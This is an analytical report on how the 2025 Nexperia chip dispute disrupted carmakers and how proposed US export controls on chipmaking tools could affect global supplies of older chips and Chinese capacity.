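The closest thing to a test came in October 2025, when carmakers suddenly lost access to some of the simplest chips they use. The chips came from Nexperia, the Dutch company whose interim chief executive complained about the shortage of basic parts in November 2026. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

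On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the Netherlands had last used in 1952. He said Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and that Europe might lose access to the company's chips in an emergency (Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)). The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions but allowed ordinary production to continue (Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025)). An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

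Beijing responded by banning exports of Nexperia's products from China, as Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025) describes. Finished chips stopped leaving Dongguan, and the Dutch head office then stopped supplying European wafers to the Chinese plants.

The missing parts were mainly diodes, small transistors and simple logic chips. S&P Global Mobility, a research firm for the car industry, notes that these are easier to replace than microcontrollers because another company's part often fits the same place on the circuit board. But carmakers bought many different parts from Nexperia, and the firm thought a carmaker was unlikely to find one supplier for all of them.

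The shortage led Honda to stop production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut back in the United States and Canada. About 110,000 vehicles were affected, according to a memo to dealers cited in CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). Honda expected the shortage to cost it 150 billion yen, and an executive blamed reliance on a single supplier for some parts (World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*). At the exchange rate in Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025), the expected cost is nearly $1 billion, almost half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

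Other companies were less severely affected. Nissan cut production at its Kyushu plant by 900 vehicles in one week and planned to cut 1,400 in another (Reuters' *Nissan Cuts Domestic Production on Nexperia Chip Shortage* (2025)). The parts maker Bosch reduced working hours or put staff on leave at two German plants and one in Portugal, where about 2,500 of 3,300 workers were affected, DIGITIMES reported. Europe's carmakers warned on 29 October that they might have to stop production within days, according to Transport Topics, but Mercedes-Benz had enough chips for the short term and Volkswagen later said its supplies were secure.

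### How supply recovered

Political decisions ended the worst of the shortage. As part of a trade deal with the United States, China agreed to let exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Honda hoped to return to normal production by about 24 November, roughly four weeks after it stopped the Mexican plant. TrendForce reported that Honda had also found some substitute parts.

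Nexperia remains split. Its Dutch head office lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell by only about 1% that year, to $2.04 billion, but the first nine months came before the split. The company says it has since arranged other supply routes and invested more in its own plants.

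Nexperia's Chinese side found local wafers. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) reports the company's claim that it reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cutoff. In November 2026 its chief executive, John Chang, said its supply chain was now local from design to packaging and that delivery times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 (ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, 2026). It was still moving existing products to the new wafers. Both claims come from the company itself, which needs to win back customers.

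By then the two sides were mostly fighting in court. Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder in November 2026, seeking what Wingtech said was $2 billion in damages (Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). A Dutch court also ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech said the order had no effect in China and that it would appeal (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

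### What the dispute can show about US controls

The dispute is good evidence that a shortage of very cheap parts can still stop car plants within weeks, despite what carmakers said about resilience after 2021. It also shows a gap in the BIS survey, which counted a chip as Chinese only if a Chinese foundry had made the wafer. Many of the missing chips that stopped Honda's plants came from wafers made in Hamburg or Manchester, so the survey would have counted them as European.

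The Nexperia shortage is much weaker evidence about export controls on tools. The chips stopped because Beijing blocked finished products and the Dutch company withheld wafers, and a ban on new tools would do neither. No American rule stopped the chips, though Washington did play a part. On 29 September, BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, which included Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. The Dutch government had been trying to get Nexperia an exemption, but it gave the chief executive's conduct as the reason for its order.

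The dispute also didn't show how quickly other suppliers could permanently replace Nexperia, because exports resumed before carmakers needed them to.

If Congress passed the MATCH Act, Beijing could retaliate by banning exports from SMIC or Hua Hong, as it did with Nexperia's, and cause a shortage of older chips much faster than the act itself could. China's commerce ministry has warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. The ministry presumably meant the effects of the controls, but it could also cause the disruption itself. Chinese chipmakers would lose foreign customers under such a ban, perhaps permanently, which may be why Beijing lifted the Nexperia ban so soon.

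### Three measures compared

Leaving retaliation aside, the three main proposals would affect the world's supply at very different speeds.

| Measure | When buyers outside China would notice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking sales of older chips to China | Within weeks or months | Shortages of goods assembled in China, but more loose chips for factories elsewhere |
| Halting sales of new tools | After a year or more | Slower growth in supply, mainly around 28 nm and in memory |
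| Ending service on installed tools | Within months, if Chinese engineers cannot take over | Loss of existing output, possibly severe |

Blocking chip sales to China, as Nikakhtar proposed, would mainly hurt the factories there that use foreign chips. China imported 479.5 billion chips of all kinds in 2023, and its own companies supplied only about 10% of its car chips, according to figures cited by Rhodium Group. Many of the imported chips leave China inside finished goods, so American customers might face a shortage of products such as washing machines even if microcontrollers were plentiful.

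A broad ban could also cover chips sent to China only for packaging. China had 38% of the world's contract packaging and testing business in 2020. If the ban stopped foreign companies from sending wafers there, it would repeat the Nexperia problem for many companies at once. BIS avoided this in 2022 with a temporary licence for advanced chips, and it would need a much larger exception for older ones.

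### Halting new tools

A halt on new tools would take away only future capacity. SEMI forecasts that China's share of capacity at 22–40 nm will rise from 37% in 2026 to 42% in 2028. If capacity elsewhere stayed the same, Chinese capacity would have to grow by about 23% to reach that share, adding nearly 9% to the world total. A complete halt could take away at most that addition by 2028, and probably less, because some of the machines for the new fabs have already arrived. If other countries expand too, China would have to add more to reach 42%, but a halt would also leave more supply in place.

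A slowdown of this size would raise prices, and it could leave some buyers without chips if demand grew quickly. Unlike Beijing's ban, it would not stop car plants within a month. Buyers would have warning and could reserve capacity elsewhere. But they could also hoard chips, which made the last shortage worse.

A ban on immersion machines would affect Chinese fabs unevenly. TrendForce notes that SMIC and Hua Hong still rely on ASML's DUV machines for less advanced chips and have few substitutes. Fabs at 65 nm and above would lose less, unless the ban also covered other machines. If it covered all machines, the loss would be much larger over time, because China accounted for 55% of planned new capacity for older chips, according to Rhodium Group in 2024.

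Foreign buyers might also bear more than their share of a shortage. Rhodium Group expects Chinese fabs to put Chinese customers first when capacity runs short. For example, a Chinese fab might make 100 wafers a week and sell 80 at home and 20 abroad. If demand at home grows by 10% and the fab cannot expand, it would sell 88 at home and only 12 abroad, cutting foreign customers' supply by 40%. Beijing could make this worse by moving immersion machines from 28 nm chips to AI processors.

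### Memory in 2026

A halt on new tools might hurt memory chips soonest, because they are already scarce. Memory makers have shifted more of their production to AI data centres, and prices for other buyers have soared in 2026. The Economist says that the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to lower prices, and that older memory chips need the same DUV machines the MATCH Act would restrict.

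Most of that supply would come from CXMT. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that China's share of the world memory market had grown from 0.6% to 5% in four years, largely because of CXMT. The company plans to build plants in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of its Hefei plants. But both versions of the MATCH Act name it among the companies that could lose access to foreign tools.

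With about 5% of the market, CXMT cannot end a worldwide shortage quickly. But when every other maker is sold out, a few per cent more supply can change prices a good deal, since computer makers will pay far more for memory rather than go without. Supporters of the bill would answer that the machines that would ease the shortage could also help Huawei, because CXMT also wants to make HBM for AI processors. They are right about that, which makes memory a harder case than car chips. A ban would immediately raise costs for buyers of ordinary computers and phones, perhaps substantially.

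### Ending service on installed tools

A service ban is potentially the most disruptive of the three. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese fabs full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would be inoperable within a year without them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, and Chinese fabs could hire them if ASML left. Parts would be a greater problem. A DUV machine uses a laser that wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply a replacement, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk concludes that no one really knows what would happen, which is a reason to be careful.

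The risk of another shortage depends as much on which companies are restricted as on the engineering. The Senate bill would cut off service to SMIC and Hua Hong even at their older fabs. Together, the two companies made 78% of the chips that the American suppliers in the BIS survey bought from Chinese foundries. Lawmakers who want to slow Chinese AI without risking another shortage would exempt the older fabs.

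### Could other fabs fill the gap?

Fabs outside China could replace some of the Chinese chips lost to wider controls, though opponents of those controls tend to assume they wouldn't. These fabs rarely run at full capacity, and a shortage would give them a reason to make more. If world capacity for older chips were 100 units, with 30 in China and 70 elsewhere, raising production elsewhere from 80% to 90% of capacity would add 7 units. That would replace just under a quarter of Chinese output, assuming the Chinese fabs had been running at full capacity and the chips were interchangeable.

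Older chips are often not interchangeable, and a carmaker has to test a replacement and approve its maker. Still, the calculation suggests that the world could absorb a modest loss, such as from a halt on new chipmaking tools, but not the failure of half of China's fabs.

Makers of older chips had some spare capacity in early 2026. UMC, a large Taiwanese foundry for older chips, used 79% of its capacity in the first quarter, according to a blog post by esimstudios (2026). Its new fab in Singapore was due to start volume production at 22 and 28 nm that year, with an initial capacity of 30,000 wafers a month (Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*).

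TSMC, by contrast, had cut output at its main 28 nm fab from about 200,000 wafers a month to 150,000 by June and was preparing to convert it to 4 nm, according to CNews' *Крупнейший в мире производитель TSMC сократил выпуск 28-нм чипов на четверть* (2026). The entire output of UMC's new fab would replace only three-fifths of that cut. Hsiao reports that Chinese foundries were running at full capacity and raising prices in the first half of the year. In November Jean-Marc Chery, the chief executive of STMicroelectronics, told a conference that some foundries and packaging companies were "disengaging" from mainstream technology, and Tilger told Reuters that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed".

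Higher prices would bring back some capacity. The foundries refused the American suppliers' work partly because it paid too little, and a buyer facing a stopped assembly line would pay more than the 10% it had saved by going to China.

During the last shortage, Chinese companies provided some of the spare supply. Customers were waiting a year or more for popular microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, and the Chinese designer GigaDevice sold them chips that fitted the same sockets. GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021, according to Rhodium Group.

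## What the controls do to Chinese supply

Chinese companies helped fill the gap in the last shortage, so buyers abroad are affected by what US controls do to Chinese output. The controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, but they may also have increased the number of older chips China makes and sells.

### The chips China can get

China's own advanced chips are scarce partly because so many fail. Industry insiders say about 40% of advanced chips work when a fab makes them with older lithography machines, compared with the usual 80% (Hindustan Times). SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of 0.14, about double that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes (Tom's Hardware). If that means 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the usual unit, about 43% of 6 cm² chips would have no defects (e^(−0.14 × 6)), close to the insiders' figure. At half the defect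 density, 66% would have none.

Chinese suppliers are still gaining customers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that they would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But that market is smaller than it would be if neither Washington nor Beijing restricted China's chip imports, so the share overstates how well Chinese AI companies are supplied.

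Chinese companies can still buy older chips abroad, or order them from TSMC at 28 and 40 nm. China spent $78.2 billion on imported chips of all kinds in January and February 2026, 39.8% more than a year earlier, according to VnEconomy's *Xuất khẩu chip của Trung Quốc tăng gần 73%* (2026). Much of the increase must have come from higher prices, since the number of chips imported grew by only 9%.

### How a ban on advanced tools could add older chips

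The controls could increase China's output of older chips in two ways. Investment could shift from advanced fabs to fabs that make older chips, as Silverado warned, and a foundry that cannot expand at 7 nm can move its engineers to older chips.

The controls can also push customers toward Chinese chips. A Chinese carmaker may prefer a European microcontroller but choose a Chinese one because it worries that Washington will restrict the European one next. Rhodium Group noted this worry among Chinese carmakers in March 2023, five months after the controls began. Once the carmaker has tested a Chinese chip and written software for it, it has little reason to switch back, so the European company can lose the customer even if Washington never restricts its chip.

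CSIS also reports that Chinese buyers are switching to domestic chips to hedge against new controls. But it gives two other reasons, government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese chips, and both would exist without the controls.

### Capacity since 2022

In March 2023 China had 27% of the world's capacity at 20–45 nm and around 30% at 50–180 nm. These shares are a reasonable baseline, because companies must have ordered nearly all of those fabs before the October 2022 rule. SEMI puts China's share at 22–40 nm at 37% in 2026. The ranges differ slightly, but not enough to explain a rise of about ten percentage points in three years.

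Rhodium Group expected much of this growth. Based on fabs that companies had already announced, it forecast that China would add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month at 50–180 nm over the next three to five years, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world. It expected China's share in that range to reach 35% within five years.

According to CSIS, China's capacity for older and commodity chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. Eight of those eleven years came before the October 2022 controls. CSIS estimates that China now has about half of the world's capacity for these chips, well above most other estimates of 30% to 40%, perhaps because CSIS includes simple commodity parts.

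### Sales, prices and full fabs

The new capacity did not bring easy profits at first. In the third quarter of 2023, Hua Hong's profit fell by 87% and its revenue by 9.7%, according to Interfax's *Китайский чипмейкер Hua Hong Semiconductor в III кв. сократил чистую прибыль* (2023). The company said demand had not recovered. Chinese foundries were also cutting prices at the time to win foreign customers. As late as November 2025, Morgan Stanley doubted that the recovery in China's older-chip business would last, because of competition between Chinese companies.

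Results for the third quarter of 2026 were much better.

| Company | Revenue | Change in revenue from a year earlier | Change in profit from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | $3.19 billion | +33.9% | +123.4% |
| Hua Hong | $987 million | +20% | +147% |
| Nexchip | 3.35 billion yuan (about $500 million) | +14.4% | About zero, per share |

SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity, up from 95.8% a year earlier, according to *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It shipped 21.4% more wafers and its revenue grew by 33.9%, so its revenue per wafer rose by about 10% (1.339 / 1.214 = 1.10), partly because it sold more of its expensive products. SMIC had also reportedly raised some prices by about 10% in late 2025.

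*Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (Feng, 2026) reports that Hua Hong's chairman, Peng Bai, said supply was tight in some segments even though the company was still expanding. The company's growth is hard to measure because it bought another chipmaker, Huali Microelectronics, during the quarter. Its revenue of $987 million was 55% higher than the $635 million it reported a year earlier. The 20% growth figure probably compares the enlarged company with last year's combined results for both businesses, which makes it the better guide. Nexchip's revenue grew but its earnings per share stayed at 0.11 yuan (*Nexchip Semiconductor A veröffentlichte Zahlen zum vergangenen Quartal* (2026)), so not every Chinese foundry has profited from the boom.

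Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, did even better, using 97% of its capacity in the same quarter, up 24 percentage points in a year. It raised its prices for logic wafers by 8% to 10% and expects to add another 10% to 20% in 2027, according to IT之家's *力积电 2026Q3 净利润环比几乎翻倍，新产能将与客户共同投资* (2026). The comparison is rough because Powerchip also makes memory, which has been unusually profitable. But a foundry outside mainland China gains little when Chinese customers switch to local suppliers, so Powerchip's results suggest that worldwide demand from AI explains most of the improvement in 2026, and US controls much less.

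### Who gets the extra chips

SMIC's extra output has gone to Chinese customers. They accounted for 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86.2% a year earlier. Its total quarterly revenue grew by a third over that year. Sales in China rose from about $2.05 billion to $2.90 billion, while sales to foreign customers fell about 11%, from about $330 million to $290 million.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that Chinese demand had grown faster and the company had shifted capacity to meet it (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026)). Rhodium Group had expected Chinese fabs to do this when capacity ran short. Some foreign customers may have left by choice, because of tariffs or the coming US purchasing ban, but either way SMIC's expansion did not bring foreign customers more chips this year.

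Zhao also credited the switch to local suppliers for some of SMIC's growth. SMIC's revenue from industrial and car chips rose by 26% in three months, although demand in those markets had hardly changed, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成* (2026). If that is right, SMIC was winning customers from other chipmakers, which frees some of those chipmakers' capacity for buyers outside China. China's expansion can therefore ease a shortage abroad even if China exports none of the extra chips, as long as the other chipmakers keep their fabs open.

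### What the 2026 export figures count

China's chip exports seem to contradict this, since their value rose by 108.1% in the first nine months of 2026 (The Straits Times' *China’s September exports soar, putting $1 trillion trade surplus in sight* (2026)). China exported 275.2 billion chips in that period for about $302 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экспорт интегральных схем из Китая в сентябре вырос в 2,4 раза* (2026). In all of 2025 it exported 349.5 billion chips for $201.9 billion.

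| | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips exported per month | 29.1 billion | 30.6 billion | +5% |
| Average value per chip | $0.58 | $1.10 | +90% |

The South China Morning Post, which ПРАЙМ cites, attributes the whole increase in value to higher prices caused by a worldwide shortage of memory chips. The monthly averages suggest that volume also contributed, but very little. A commentator quoted in Global Times' *China’s semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (2026) thought China's technological progress was more important than the memory shortage. That progress may help explain why China had memory chips to sell, but not why the average chip was suddenly worth almost twice as much.

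Memory made up 60% to 70% of the value of China's chip exports in the first half of 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *上半年中國晶片出口逾1.2兆元人民幣 逆襲成第一大出口商品* (2026). Much of it came from plants owned by two South Korean companies, Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. All other chip exports, including those used in cars and appliances, were worth $53 billion to $71 billion. The export boom is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies are flooding the world with older chips.

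Production grew much faster than exports. China made 279.8 billion chips in the first half of 2026, 23.1% more than a year earlier. The export figures may include chips that foreign companies sent to China only for packaging, so subtracting exports from production does not reliably show how many chips stayed. But the difference in growth is consistent with SMIC's results and with most of the extra chips going to factories in China. Some of them later leave the country inside phones, cars and washing machines.

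Memory prices have also given the Chinese company CXMT a great deal of money to expand. It forecast revenue of 265 billion to 270 billion yuan (about $40 billion) for the first nine months of 2026, more than eight times the figure a year before (Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026)). It expected a profit of nearly $20 billion, after a loss in the same period of 2025. CXMT can now pay for new fabs without much help from the state, provided foreign companies are still allowed to sell it the tools.

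### Buying machines abroad and at home

Lithography purchases are the best evidence that restrictions on the most advanced tools shifted Chinese spending to the next best ones. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. CNAS says Chinese buyers bought 70% of the immersion lithography machines ASML sold in 2024.

China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, by one estimate. The estimate presumably covers only immersion machines, and it fits Brown's import figures.

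Fabs may have bought many of these machines early because they expected a ban. If so, the controls changed the timing of China's purchases more than the long-run total, and the slower sales since then support this. China's share of ASML's sales fell to 33% in 2025 and 19% in the first nine months of 2026, partly because AI companies' suppliers outside China bought much more. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) attributes the lower Chinese revenue to export controls.

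*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study by the South Korean research institute KIEP, found that Chinese imports of chipmaking tools fell by 32.5% after October 2022. The fall was greatest in regions with advanced fabs and foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, while Dutch exports to China increased. Both changes would be expected if the controls hit advanced production and left money for lithography machines that were still legal. The overall fall was probably temporary, since China's spending on foreign tools rose in 2023.

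Chinese toolmakers have also gained. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Beijing now requires chipmakers seeking a permit for a new or expanded fab to show that at least half of its equipment will come from Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*. This unpublished rule makes the effect of the US controls harder to isolate, because a chipmaker that buys a Chinese etching tool may be worried about US restrictions or may just need the permit.

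Progress varies by type of machine. TrendForce finds that Chinese toolmakers are taking business from Western and Japanese companies in equipment for older chips, but are no near-term threat to ASML in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says several of its simpler "dry" DUV lithography machines, which print without water, have run reliably on Chinese production lines and helped make more than 10 million wafers. Immersion machines are further behind. The first domestic ones were due to reach SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026, but they still contain critical parts from Japan (TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026)).

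### Studies of Chinese companies

Several economists have tried to measure how US controls affect Chinese companies. Their studies mostly cover the Entity List or an older rule, and none measures how the October 2022 rule affected China's capacity to make older chips.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024. Of 1,227 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, 149 had enough data. The paper compares how each company's results changed after it was listed with the change at similar companies that BIS had not listed by then. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession.

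On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The drop in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on profit or solvency (the ability to pay debts). The economists conclude that listing makes companies smaller but does not usually force them out of business.

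The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first, because the sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of data after listing. This excludes companies that collapsed quickly. The database also overrepresents larger and more international companies.

SMIC does not fit the average. BIS listed it in December 2020, yet its revenue grew from $6.32 billion in 2023 to $9.33 billion in 2025. Licences for American tools, state support and its Chinese customers' lack of alternatives probably all helped. The study covers many industries, so its average is a poor guide to a large foundry whose growth Beijing is determined to sustain.

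*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether controls encourage research. It used a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. US officials had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The economists could therefore compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

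Companies that had relied on the controlled goods imported 89.5% less of them from the United States than their earlier average, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The companies' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods. This supports Triolo's argument that controls help Chinese suppliers learn. But a patent does not show that a supplier can build a machine that works reliably in a fab, and immersion lithography is much harder to copy than most of the goods in the 2007 rule.

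Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022. They found no such increase in the listed companies' research spending, either in total or relative to company size. The difference may come from the kind of control. The 2007 rule restricted only certain goods, while listing restricts nearly all American goods, and a company that has lost half its revenue has less to spend on research.

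Albertson and colleagues cite other studies in which listing did increase research spending relative to sales. But that ratio can rise just because sales fall. If a company's sales fall by 58% and its research budget stays the same, the ratio rises to 2.4 times its old level (1 / 0.42).

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in fields that US restrictions affected, relative to fields they did not. Chinese applications abroad fell too, perhaps because Chinese companies expected to sell less there. Companies file patents where they hope to do business, so these results are better evidence that the two countries' markets are separating than that either country is inventing less.

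### How much did the controls cause?

The controls cannot have started the expansion in older chips, because Beijing's plans and subsidies came first. The shortage then gave Chinese chipmakers high prices and eager customers. The Vanguard and NXP plant in Singapore took about 22 months to build. If Chinese fabs take as long, then when BIS issued its rule, companies had already planned most of the fabs that would open before the autumn of 2024.

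SMIC's subsidies allow a rough test of whether state support grew faster after the controls. The company recorded $157 million in Chinese government subsidies in 2018, $289 million in 2022 and $473 million in 2025, according to an analysis of its accounts by Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore (聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026)). The subsidies grew about 16% a year before the controls and 18% a year after them, so growth hardly accelerated.

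But subsidies are only part of the support. Minority investors, who include national and local government funds, put $1.92 billion into SMIC's subsidiaries in 2025, mostly to build fabs. Those investments may have grown faster because of the controls. SMIC was also under US pressure before October 2022, since it had been on the Entity List for almost two years by then.

The controls probably did more to change which foreign machines Chinese fabs bought and when, and to persuade customers to try local chips, than to increase China's older-chip capacity. China seems likely to have somewhat more of that capacity than it would have had without the controls. But most of the growth since 2022 would probably have happened anyway, and the AI boom has kept the new fabs full in 2026.

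The record of the memory maker YMTC is a reason to doubt confident predictions that the controls will succeed or fail. YMTC had almost 5% of world sales of NAND flash memory when the October 2022 rule took effect, and BIS put it on the Entity List that December. A few months later, Rhodium Group wrote that the controls had forced YMTC out of the competitive market, and doubted that $7 billion in new state money would solve its difficulty in getting tools. By 2026, according to 鉅亨網, YMTC had 13% of the NAND market, level with the American companies Micron and SanDisk.

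### What overcapacity means

People who say China has overcapacity in older chips can mean that its fabs stand idle, that it makes more chips than it uses, or that it has fabs no private investor would have paid for.

Chinese fabs are not idle now. SMIC is using nearly all of its capacity, and Kilcrease and Gertz noted earlier that the major Chinese makers of older chips were using a normal share of theirs. The claim that Chinese fabs were idle was more plausible in 2023, when Hua Hong's profit collapsed, but that was a bad year for much of the industry.

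China uses more chips than it makes, measured by value. In January and February 2026, it imported $35 billion more in chips than it exported. It could still have a surplus in some older chips, because the total includes expensive processors and memory that it cannot make in sufficient numbers.

State support is the best evidence for overcapacity. SMIC's subsidies between 2018 and 2025 came to $2.72 billion, or 49% of its operating profit. Without them, it would have made an operating loss in four of those eight years, including 2023. Tung works for a government whose foundries compete with SMIC, but he also notes that it would have made $637 million in 2025 without subsidies. SMIC can therefore make money on its own now, though it might not have built so much in the bad years without state support. USTR's findings of November 2026 rest on this last meaning of overcapacity.

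Tung's figures also weaken the fear that SMIC is driving out its competitors. Its share of world foundry revenue was 5.3% in both 2022 and 2025. The share was no higher in 2025 partly because AI companies spent so much on advanced chips from TSMC, so SMIC may still have gained share in the market for older chips. The danger to foreign competitors is greater once demand weakens, because they might have to close when prices fall, while fabs that the Chinese state helped to build will not close for that reason alone.

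### Supply under the present controls, the MATCH Act and looser rules

If the United States keeps the present controls, China will probably keep adding capacity for older chips, and SEMI's forecast that it will have 42% of world capacity at 22–40 nm by 2028 is reasonable. This assumes that ASML is still allowed to sell most of its immersion machines to Chinese fabs and that suppliers can deliver on time. SMIC's Zhao said in November that tools were arriving more slowly because suppliers worldwide were stretched. He also said many in the industry expect a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027, with supply staying short until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC benefits if customers believe this and book early, but Powerchip's planned price rises also suggest a shortage. In that case, foreign buyers would get few extra Chinese chips before 2028, but might get many more afterwards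 if demand cools as the new fabs open.

Under the MATCH Act, China's growth would depend on its own immersion machines. UBS expects China to produce them in high volume within two to five years, but not to have its own EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The table shows how many immersion machines China might have at the end of 2029. It starts from the present 343 and assumes that none wear out and a ban stops imports from January 2027. Except in the last row, it also assumes that China builds five machines in 2026, 20 in 2027 and twice as many each year after that.

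| Assumption | Machines at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Imports of 90 a year, as in 2024 and 2025 | 758 |
| Imports of 45 a year | 623 |
| No imports | 488 |
| No imports, and no Chinese machines after 2026 for lack of foreign parts | 348 |

The outcome in the last row is possible because the act would also cut off parts to Chinese toolmakers, which still need parts from Japan. If they kept getting those parts, China would have 22% to 36% fewer machines than if it could import machines, but about 40% more than today.

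Output of older chips could fall by more than these percentages. If Beijing reserved 200 machines for advanced chips with or without imports, older fabs would have 558 machines with imports of 90 a year and 288 without them, or 48% fewer. Foreign customers would probably lose their chips first, as SMIC's foreign customers did this year. Fabs at 65 nm and above would be better off, because China already makes some of the dry lithography machines they use. All of this assumes that the installed machines keep running, which a strict ban on servicing could prevent.

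Looser controls would help China's production of advanced chips most. If Washington accepted Triolo's proposals and the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines to China, Chinese fabs would gain a technology that UBS does not expect them to develop themselves within a decade. If better tools raised SMIC's yield from 40% to the usual 80%, it would get twice as many working AI processors from each wafer. Memory would probably become cheaper too, because CXMT has the money to expand and could easily buy tools.

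If Washington eased the controls, China's supply of older chips would change more slowly than its supply of advanced ones. Existing fabs would keep producing, though China might build fewer new ones at 28 nm and above if some money and engineers moved to advanced chips. But customers would remember that Washington could tighten the rules again, and Beijing would still demand that new fabs use Chinese tools. Beijing has also held back imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed them, so Chinese companies might not be free to return to foreign suppliers.
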